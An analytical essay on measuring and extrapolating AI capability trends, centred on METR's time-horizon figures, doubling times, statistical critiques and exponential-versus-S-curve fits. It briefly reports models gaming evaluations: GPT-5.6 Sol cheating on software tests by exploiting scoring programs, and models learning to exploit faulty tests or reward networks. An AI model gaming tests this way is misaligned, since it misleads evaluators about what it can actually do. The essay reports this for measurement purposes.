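The table gives 50% horizons on Time Horizon 1.1. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | Before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | Before |
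| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours | After |

METR's first estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon, about 14.5 hours, seems to have overstated the jump from Opus 4.5, but most of the jump remains. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post by a METR staff member, notes that the two models were released only two and a half months apart.

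Changing the tasks can affect a measured horizon more than the correction did. The forum user tdo (2025) recorded in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the older suite, Time Horizon 1.0. The same model's horizon was 56% longer on the new suite. Values from the two suites therefore don't belong in the same series, although commentators often mix them.

METR fits an exponential trend to the time horizons of models that set a record at release. The doubling time depends on the trend's start date and the task suite.

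| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, original suite | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2019–2025, old and new suites combined | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Recent models, suite of November 2026 | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

The three middle rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which predates the correction. METR didn't rerun models from before 2023 on the new suite, so the row for the longest window combines new estimates with the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, describes the two faster trends as covering 2024–25 and 2025 alone. Its headline figure of tenfold growth a year, or a doubling about every 3.5 months, is a compromise between them.

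The choice of window affects the extrapolation far more than the 20% correction for the statistical mistake does. Starting from 16 hours, the 196-day trend leads to about 58 hours a year later and the 89-day trend to about 275. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and two years at the 89-day pace contain about eight doublings. If the correction lowered only the last value in such a series, the doubling time between the end points would lengthen from 89 days to about 93.

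Short windows reflect current methods, but they rest on few models, and a single strong release near the end can make the line much steeper. The long window covers far more growth, from GPT-2's two-second horizon to several hours, but it combines models built in quite different ways. METR's data show the acceleration, but they can't establish which pace will last.

On 20 November 2026, METR published new horizons from tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying an account in The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

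A working week is about what the trend would have predicted. At a doubling every 3.6 months, 16 hours grows to between 42 and 51 hours in five to six months, roughly the time between METR's test of Mythos Preview and the release of Astra. The match only weakly confirms the trend, because the 16 hours were a lower bound and the November suite has different tasks. But it is evidence against the idea that progress stopped when the old suite ran out of difficult tasks.

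METR also added tasks that a program can't score. It asked models to design new evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. Still, Faisal notes that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR used too few tasks of this kind to estimate a doubling time for judgement.

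### How firm the long horizons are

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 added longer tasks, but still has only 31 of eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of those and estimated the time for the other 26. The longest tasks in the suite take about 30 hours.

That leaves little evidence for estimating a horizon of 12 or 16 hours. To find where success falls to 50%, METR needs tasks on both sides of that point, including a fair number that the model fails. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* counts 19 software-engineering tasks longer than eight hours and reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. A few lucky or unlucky results can move the estimate by hours. METR's first published horizon for Opus 4.6 had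 a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. With Mythos Preview, METR added a warning that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. In June 2026, METR published three horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated, and did not regard the results as robust. Suppose a model passes 50 of 100 runs on one-hour tasks, 10 of them by exploiting the scoring program. Its success rate is 50% if those runs count as successes, 44% if they are left out, and 40% if they count as failures. Its horizon would then be 60, 46 or 38 minutes, assuming a β of 0.6 and the same shift in the odds at every task length.

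Counting a cheating run as a failure is reasonable because the model didn't do the work, but it may underrate the model, which might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut. Leaving the run out avoids that judgement but makes the result depend on which tasks happen to offer shortcuts. More testing on the same tasks would not remove this ambiguity.

The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR lacked usable measurements for 29% of tasks in the whole suite and used an expert's estimate instead. For the rest, it averaged the successful attempts and treated the result as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons and doubling times, which made the confidence intervals for the horizons 14% wider. If the human times for all tasks were off in the same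 direction by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would move up or down by a factor of 2.3.

Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Someone who gives up would probably have needed longer than the people who finished, so leaving out the failures makes tasks look shorter than they are. But METR thinks its times are probably too long, because its contractors lack the background knowledge professionals have in their own jobs.

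The doubling time, by contrast, moved by less than 10% in every variation. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor, and the ratio between two models' horizons doesn't change. Only an error that varies with task length can change the doubling time. For example, an increase from 4 minutes to 16 hours is about 7.9 doublings. If METR's times were right for the short tasks but double the true times for the long ones, the real increase would be 6.9 doublings, and the doubling time would be about 14% longer.

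ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR assigned harder tasks to stronger professionals, who would have finished them faster than its other contractors could. The long tasks would then look shorter than they should, and the true pace of improvement would be higher than the published one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this. For tasks of eight hours or more, the times could instead be too long, since almost all of them are estimates.

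### What a tenfold gain means

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, who are statisticians at Berkeley, tested that assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, f, which may rise quickly in one place and slowly in another but never falls:

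log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is the model's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty for a model. If f is a straight line, the formula is the same as METR's, except that Nguyen and Fithian use one slope, β, for all the models. A fuller version gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around the curve, and allows related tasks to resemble each other. It also allows repeated runs on the same task to agree more often than they would by chance.

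They found that f is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, tasks that take people longer are barely harder for models, so a small gain in ability can raise a model's horizon from a few minutes to half an hour. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

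As an invented example, suppose difficulty normally rises by one unit with each doubling of human time, but by only a tenth of a unit in the flat stretch. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so going from 3 minutes to 30 would take 0.33 units of ability, and going from 30 minutes to five hours would take 3.3 units.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their models on results left out of the fit. They split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from curves fitted to the other four. Keeping each family in one group prevented the curves from being tested on near-copies of tasks used to fit them. Both models scored better on average than a shared-slope version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% confidence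 intervals. The number of minutes published for GPT-4o and its contemporaries is therefore doubtful.

This criticism weakens the units more than the upward trend. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted ability, α, directly, stretching its scale to match METR's. The points were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than the new horizons from their own method were. METR's straight line seems to track general ability on the suite fairly well, although part of its scale in minutes is wrong. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and their method doesn't use release dates, so it can't build a trend into the results.

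For extrapolation, the problem is with the longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight part of the curve to continue for tasks longer than those in the present suite. A model could go from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a working week with a small improvement if difficulty barely rises over that range, but it would need a large improvement if difficulty rises steeply. Until researchers have enough long tasks with measured human times, forecasts of month-long horizons rest on an untested assumption about how difficulty increases with task length.

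The relation between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is for models also varies by field. Human time predicts model success well across METR's software tasks as a whole, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR found little connection between the two on tasks that involve understanding videos.

### Does a model fail at a constant rate?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested in 2025 that a simpler rule might explain why success falls on longer tasks. Suppose a model has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of human working time. To succeed at a two-hour task, it must survive the first hour and then the second, so its chance is the square of its chance at one hour. If h is again the 50% horizon, the rule is:

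p = 2^(−t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon, h, as the half-life. It is useful because h determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is h × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32h, so the 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. The 99% horizon should be about one sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of 14 minutes or less.

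The table compares this rule with METR's curve for the model in the earlier example, which had a 60-minute horizon and a β of 0.6.

| Human time for the task | METR's curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 8% | 0.002% |

The two are set to agree at one hour. A constant failure rate implies a higher success rate than METR's curve on shorter tasks and a much faster drop in success on longer ones. Published 50% and 80% horizons allow a direct test. The values used here come from the old suite, with those for o3 and GPT-5 as tdo recorded them.

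| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon if the rate were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 | 30 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 | 93 minutes |

All three ratios exceed 3.1, and they grow from one model to the next. Measurement error could account for part of the gap. METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than twenty, and commenters on *METR Time Horizons* suspected that noise had inflated the recent 50% values. Even so, dividing the lower end of that interval by the published 80% value gives about 4.

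A mixture of tasks would produce ratios of this size even if the failure rate were constant within each task. If a model had a half-life of 15 minutes on half of the tasks and 10 hours on the other half, its overall success rate would fall to 80% at about 11 minutes, mostly because of failures on the first kind of task. It would fall to 50% only at about 59 minutes, when the model would fail nearly all of the first kind and still succeed at most of the second. The ratio would be 5.6, close to GPT-5's.

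METR's data contain this kind of variation. GPT-5 always solved some tasks of about two hours and never solved others. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs by one model on one task had the same result in 83% of cases, whereas independent runs at METR's fitted success rates would have agreed in about 60%. Failures are therefore concentrated in particular tasks. Ord's rule may still describe how errors accumulate within one task, but it needs a different failure rate for each kind of task, so the 50% horizon no longer determines the horizons at other success rates.

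The choice of success rate also affects how fast progress appears. In the seven months between the releases of o3 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon on the old suite tripled, while the 80% horizon grew by only about a third. The 80% horizon later rose too, reaching about four hours with Mythos Preview by Naam's reading of METR's chart. That value comes from the new suite, however, so it isn't directly comparable with Opus 4.5's 27 minutes on the old one. METR considers the long-run trends at the two success rates very similar, but over periods of less than a year they can differ enough that one supports a claim of rapid progress and the other of near stagnation.

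## Why gains arrive as jumps

The time horizon on METR's suite more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months apart. A jump like that can come from the scoring rule, a new method, a larger training run, the timing of releases, or the software around a model, and often from several of these at once. The cause matters to a forecaster because a harsh scoring rule may hide a smooth trend that can be extrapolated, while a jump from a new method is little help in predicting when someone will invent the next one.

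### When every step must be right

Suppose a program takes 100 steps to write and a single wrong step ruins it. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it writes 0.99^100, or about 37%, of such programs correctly. At 99.9% per step, it writes about 90% correctly. An improvement of less than one percentage point in step accuracy therefore raises the share of working programs by more than 50 percentage points.

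Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, count steps where Ord's constant-failure rule counts minutes. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of success falls to s after H steps:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
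| 99.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles a model's horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. A model whose per-step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75% improves by less each time, but its horizon keeps doubling. Scores on short tests can therefore flatten while the horizon grows exponentially. The doubling continues only if the error rate keeps halving. If 0.1% of steps always went wrong, perhaps because instructions were ambiguous, the horizon could never pass 693 steps.

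Real errors are not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total, a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, the best of seven open models on this test, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its success rate fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more new ones. The formula overestimates the success of a model that behaves like this and underestimates that of a coding agent that runs tests and repairs its mistakes. It is therefore better for explaining how a jump can arise than for predicting its size.

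### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about this effect in 2022 and 2023, when language models seemed to acquire abilities suddenly as they grew. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. One example is simple arithmetic. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters.

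Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule produced the jumps. If a sum has a five-digit answer, a model that gets each digit right half the time gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 80% per digit it succeeds 33% of the time, and at 95%, 77%. Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of four sizes on arithmetic. Performance jumped when only a perfect answer counted, but rose smoothly when they counted wrong digits. The small models scored zero partly because the tests were short. On a larger set of questions, even these models beat chance.

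"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules: exact match with the right answer and multiple-choice grading. Neither rule gives credit for near misses. A model that assigns 32% probability to the right option and 34% to a wrong one scores zero, but a small shift in those probabilities would give it full marks.

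Wei and colleagues had already conceded that exact-match scoring can hide gradual improvement. They considered this explanation incomplete because it didn't account for jumps on classification tasks or sudden improvements in intermediate steps. Their measurements also show that smoother scores have limited use for forecasting. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the models' prediction error fell steadily while their task scores stayed near chance, but this didn't indicate the model size at which those scores would rise.

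Later work still found some jumps. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pre-training loss, their average error in predicting text. On certain tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even under continuous scoring. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes a different cause, chance differences between training runs. Its experiments trained many small models on addition, varying only the random starting conditions, and tested them on longer sums than those used in training. At many sizes, the models split into a successful group and an unsuccessful one. A researcher who trains one model of each size can therefore see a jump when an unlucky run at one size is followed by a lucky run at the next.

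Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci's review, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), doubt that benchmark curves can settle the matter and ask for evidence that a model has reorganised internally. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still presented the suddenness as contested. Before calling a gain unforeseeable, it makes sense to check whether a score that gives partial credit was already rising. The jump still matters if it was, because someone who needs a working program gets little from one that is 95% right.

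### A new way to train

Reasoning models are the clearest recent example of a new method. In OpenAI's own tests, published in September 2024, GPT-4o performed at about the 11th percentile of human entrants on programming-contest problems, while o1, the company's first reasoning model, performed at the 89th. o1 also used much more computation per answer.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, explained its version of the training in January 2025. A program rewards each attempt in a group at the same problem, in the simplest case with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training strengthens or weakens the attempt according to its advantage:

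advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model may therefore make no progress on a kind of task until it occasionally succeeds, then improve quickly. DeepSeek reported that this training alone took an experimental model from 15.6% to 71.0% on a 2024 mathematics competition.

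The scoring rule can magnify such a gain. Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, answering without intermediate working, could not complete even four steps of their adding task in a single turn. R1, the reasoning model built on the same base, completed more than 100. Under their formula, a model with a 50% chance of completing four steps has 84% accuracy per step, while a model with the same chance of completing 100 steps has 99.3%.

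Code was unusually well placed to benefit. Open-source projects contain many past bugs, along with their fixes and the tests that confirm them, and developers can turn these into practice problems. Running a test costs little compared with paying a programmer to read the code, so a model can practise on an enormous number of attempts. A coding agent can also run tests while it works, so training rewards the same cycle of trying, checking and correcting that the agent uses later. Mathematics problems with known answers share some of these advantages. However, training improves whatever the tests detect. A model can learn to exploit a faulty test, and few tests measure whether another programmer can understand the code.

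Only some qualities of an image can be checked automatically. A program can read the lettering in a picture or count the objects. In 2025 Jie Liu and colleagues used such checks in Flow-GRPO, which adapts DeepSeek's training method to image models. They raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on GenEval from 63% to 95% and its accuracy at rendering text from 59% to 92%. But GenEval's detector matches human judgments less often on images from newer models, and a model trained on its scores may learn its mistakes. For beauty or style, developers can train a second network to predict which picture people will prefer, but the image model can learn to raise that network's score without making pictures people like more.

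Image models also improve indirectly when a reasoning model plans the picture. In GenOlympiad, this helped greatly with dice puzzles but did not help with spatial reasoning, so only part of the progress in code carries over to images this way. The larger jumps in image generation came from changes in how the picture is made, such as the move from adversarial networks to diffusion.

### A larger run

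Training compute can rise in steps even when a developer's supply of chips grows smoothly, because very large runs are expensive and companies do few of them. If a developer's compute grows fourfold a year but it trains a new flagship model only every 18 months, each flagship is trained with eight times the compute of the last.

Wei and colleagues describe a task on which a larger model succeeded after researchers had suggested that the method was the problem. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that a network that reads text in both directions might be needed. Google's PaLM also read text in only one direction. Its 62-billion-parameter version failed too, but the 540-billion-parameter version, trained with about eight times the compute, scored above chance. The test is a two-way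 choice, so the scoring rule may have made the rise look more sudden. Even so, the case shows that a model can fail at a task before its method has reached its limit.

### Releases and the software around a model

The public sees a developer's progress only when the developer releases something. A company that improves steadily but releases models twice a year appears to make two jumps a year, and holding a model back for three months makes the next jump look larger. OpenAI reportedly had a prototype of its reasoning method by November 2023, ten months before the public saw o1. The rate of progress measured between two releases therefore depends partly on release timing, and averaging over several releases and developers reduces this effect.

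The software around a model can change its results without any retraining. On the original SWE-bench, GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3% of the problems when a simple search program supplied it with files and it had to write the fix in one attempt. In the spring of 2024, researchers at Princeton released SWE-agent, which let the same model open files, edit them and run commands, and the model then solved 12.5%. A chart of the best score at each date would show this as a ninefold improvement in AI, although the model's parameters had not changed. Gains of this kind can come quickly once a model is good enough to use the tools, but the gain from adding a particular set of tools comes only once.

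### Claude Mythos Preview, read two ways

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* explains why it looked like a break in the trend to some people and an ordinary step to others.

The case for a break uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks. Anthropic's chart puts Opus 4.6 at roughly 153 and Mythos Preview at roughly 161. Earlier models had gained between 15 and 16 points a year, so this gain of eight points in two months was about six months of progress. Anthropic also fitted a trend line with a bend at Opus 4.6, where the slope rises from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, but when the bend is placed one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, the slope rises only from 15.5 to 28.8. The steeper estimate therefore depends heavily on a single data point.

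The opposite case compares Mythos Preview with all developers' models. Epoch had published no score for it, so outsiders converted Anthropic's figure to Epoch's scale and got about 161, which Todd thinks is slightly too high. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and a gain of 15 points a year would give 160 eight months later, about one point below the estimate.

A reader pointed out to Todd that both cases use the same data from Anthropic. They are compatible if Anthropic had been behind the leading models and caught up, because then the company sped up but the frontier did not. Todd thinks catching up, or chance, is one of the two most likely explanations for the jump. The other is an unusually large training run, since Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much bigger model. He doubts that AI assistance sped up Anthropic's researchers enough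 to explain the jump. Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research, but has withheld the details.

Coding agents may have jumped more than the general index shows. Todd expected an 80% time horizon of about six hours, compared with one hour for Opus 4.6. Naam later read four hours from METR's chart, which is less than Todd expected but still two doublings in two months.

Later releases help test the steep slope. GPT-6 Astra led the ECI with 166 about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Starting from an estimated 161, the old pace of about 15 points a year predicts 167, a slope of 28.8 predicts 173, and a slope of 67.4 predicts 189. An error of a few points in the starting value would still leave the steepest forecast far too high. On the general index, extrapolating from the longer trend would have been much more accurate than extrapolating from the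 two months before Mythos Preview.

### What past jumps license

Forecasters can plan around the release calendar and, to some extent, around large training runs, which companies schedule in advance. New methods are harder, because the record holds so few of them. The simplest model treats them as a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a constant average rate, λ. The chance of none in the next t years is then:

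P(none) = e^(−λt)

Suppose someone counts three new methods in the past five years. The best estimate of λ is then 0.6 a year, and the chance of no new method in the next two years is e^(−1.2), or 30%. But an estimate based on three events is very uncertain. The usual 95% interval runs from 0.12 a year, at which three or more events in five years would have a 2.5% chance, to 1.75 a year, at which three or fewer would. Across that interval, the chance of two years without a new method falls from 78% to 3%.

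The count depends on what qualifies as a new method. Including only changes in how developers train language models gives a smaller number than also including agent software and image planning.

| New methods counted in five years | Best estimate per year | Chance of none in two years | Range from the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 45% | 6% to 91% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 30% | 3% to 78% |
| 6 | 1.2 | 9% | 0.5% to 41% |

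Even these ranges are too narrow, because they are based on a constant rate. More researchers and more compute could raise the rate, and running out of easy ideas could lower it. The calculation also doesn't estimate how much a new method would improve the models.

Scott Alexander makes a bolder estimate in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He is answering people who think that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across all mental work) must be far away because language models can never become AGI and a new paradigm is needed. Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. In his version, the chance that it ends within the next s years is s / (t + s). The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is nine years old, so the formula gives a 3/12, or 25%, chance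 of an equally important advance within three years. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in about five years.

Readers objected that this is a statistical argument from one data point. One found it odd that if a successor to the transformer were eight years away, the rule would predict a longer wait each year until it arrived. Others defended this as the right response to ignorance, since a long wait is evidence that the event is rare. The reader who raised the problem agreed but replied that forecasters are less ignorant here, because they know the dates of earlier advances, and the gaps have been shrinking. That is a fair criticism of the estimate, but it doesn't support the view that Alexander attacks, since shorter gaps would bring the next paradigm closer.

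The rule is also as sensitive to definitions as the Poisson count. Alexander's list of landmarks ends with reasoning models in 2024. Because that was two years ago, the rule gives a 50% chance of something comparable within the next two years, but only an 18% chance of something comparable to the transformer in the same period.

Alexander also claims that a new paradigm need not disturb the trend. He argues that companies will keep enlarging language models while that works, and if it stops working, they will try the alternatives already available and continue at the same rate from where they left off. According to an argument in the discussion of *Foom and Doom 1*, an essay about sudden leaps in AI, the transition could also be smooth because a new approach is likely to be weak at first, and developers may combine it with language models before it is strong enough to replace them.

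Reasoning models only partly fit this. They grew out of existing language models, but they arrived while larger training runs were still producing gains, and Epoch found that their trend was two to three times as steep as other models'. Nothing guarantees, either, that a workable alternative will be ready when an old method runs out. A trend line fitted across several past methods already includes their average contribution, so anyone who extends it assumes that new methods will keep arriving at about the same pace.

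## Exponential or S-curve: what curve fitting can settle

Extending a trend line requires choosing a shape as well as a slope. METR draws its time horizons as an exponential, while some critics fit S-curves to the same numbers. Commentators often blur the two. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* disagrees with the business professor Ethan Mollick, who wrote of exponential improvements everywhere and then clarified that he technically meant logistic (S-shaped) ones. The distinction matters more the closer the ceiling is, and early data provide very little information about how close that is.

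### Why early data hide the ceiling

In the formulas for the two curves, h is the time horizon, h₀ is its value at the start, t is the time since then and r is the initial growth rate:

exponential: h = h₀e^(rt)

logistic: h = K / (1 + (K/h₀ − 1)e^(−rt))

An exponential always grows at the rate r, so it doubles every ln 2 / r. A logistic curve grows at the rate r(1 − h/K), where h is the horizon and K is the ceiling. When the horizon is at 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than it would be with no ceiling.

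The table follows a logistic curve that initially doubles every 120 days. The middle column gives the doubling time implied by the growth rate at that moment, and the last column gives how long the most recent doubling took.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Doubling time at the current rate | Duration of the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 121 days | 121 days |
| 10% | 133 days | 129 days |
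| 25% | 160 days | 147 days |
| 50% | 240 days | 190 days |

This S-curve takes only 190 days to double from a quarter of its ceiling to half, but it will never complete another doubling. The slowdown is also hard to detect early. The curve takes about 380 days to go from 10% of its ceiling to the inflection point at 50%, so a year before the inflection its percentage growth rate is only about a tenth lower than at the start.

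Rearranging the growth formula gives the ceiling implied by a measured slowdown, where T₀ is the original doubling time and T is the current one:

K = h / (1 − T₀/T)

Suppose the best model has a 16-hour horizon and the original doubling time was 120 days. A current doubling time of 150 days implies a ceiling of 80 hours, 133 days implies about 160 hours, and 126 days implies about 340 hours. If the doubling time is still 120 days, the formula gives no ceiling. A 13-day error in measuring the current doubling time is therefore enough to change the estimate from no ceiling to one of about 160 hours, or a month of full-time work.

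Exponential and logistic curves can look almost the same in past data. For example, an exponential and two logistic curves, with ceilings of 160 and 1,600 hours, can all pass through 16 hours today and share the 120-day initial doubling time. A year ago, the exponential was at 117 minutes and the logistic curves were at 128 and 118 minutes. Three years from now, the exponential will be at about 8,900 hours and the logistic curves at about 158 and 1,360 hours.

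In its FAQ, METR says a logistic curve is a poor fit because growth in time horizons shows no sign of slowing. It adds that when only the left side of the curve is available, small differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings. The second is the stronger reason not to use a logistic curve, because one with a very high ceiling fits data that show no slowing just as well as an exponential does, but adds a ceiling that nobody can estimate. METR did find that an exponential fitted its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a fixed date.

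A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's results, up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, modelled ability over time with four curves: a steady exponential, two that accelerate beyond it, and one that levels off. All four predicted the individual successes and failures about equally well, so the data do little to show which is right, even with older models back to 2019 included. Their forecasts differed widely, however. The curve that levels off almost never reached a time horizon of one month, while the other three were bound to reach it eventually.

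### Measurement error is larger than the slowdown

A forecaster has to distinguish a doubling time of 120 days from one of 160 to notice that a curve has reached a quarter of its ceiling. Current measurements at the frontier are not precise enough for this. METR (2026) estimates, in a March note on its modelling assumptions, that the choice of tasks alone makes a horizon uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction. A horizon that doubles every 120 days doubles about three times in a year. If the last measurement in that year is twice or half the true value, the measured doubling time is 90 days or 179.

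*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5 to 66 hours and concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact. The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are even less certain because METR (2026) detected more cheating by that model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Depending on how METR treated those runs, the horizon came out anywhere from 11.3 to over 270 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes 4.6 doublings, or about 18 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 120 days.

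Averaging over many models removes some of this noise, but not the errors they share from being tested on the same tasks. Errors at the top of the range matter especially, because that is where an S-curve would first diverge from an exponential. METR found that most reasonable changes to its method lower the 50% horizons of the newest models and affect older ones less. Other ways of relating success to task length lowered recent horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a few public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them.

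A 40% cut in the last value, from dropping 34 of the 228 tasks, would lengthen the doubling time measured over one year from 120 days to 158 if nothing else changed. A logistic curve slows by almost exactly the same amount by the time it reaches a quarter of its ceiling.

METR's formula can lower a model's horizon when the model does better. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted success curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length.

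### The shape depends on the scale

A score in percent has a known ceiling, so an S-curve is the natural choice for it. The usual way to straighten such a curve is to convert the score into odds, p / (1 − p), which grow exponentially if the curve is logistic with a ceiling of 100%. Anthropic's reported scores on FrontierSWE v2, 56.3% for Fable 5.1 and 69.9% for Fable 5.2, correspond to odds of 1.29 and 2.32, an increase of 80%. Two more increases of 80% would bring the score to about 81% and then 88%, whereas two more equal steps in points would bring it to 97%. Extrapolating the odds keeps the projected score below 100%, but the projection can still be too high if the real maximum is lower, as it was on SWE-bench Verified because of its faulty tests.

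Image generation shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. People judged the same models on GenEval and on the harder GenEval 2. The table compares the models' progress on each, from Stable Diffusion 2.1 (December 2022) to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (October 2024), and then to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (August 2025).

| Measure of pace | Up to October 2024 | After October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, points per month | 1.6 | 1.6 |
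| GenEval 2, points per month | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| GenEval, time for the odds to double | 10 months | 5 months |
| GenEval 2, time for the odds to double | 8 months | 7 months |

The same human judgments show an acceleration only on the harder test when gains are measured in percentage points, but almost entirely on the easier test when they are measured in odds. Three models are too few to establish a trend on any scale, but this reversal comes from the choice of scale, not the sample size.

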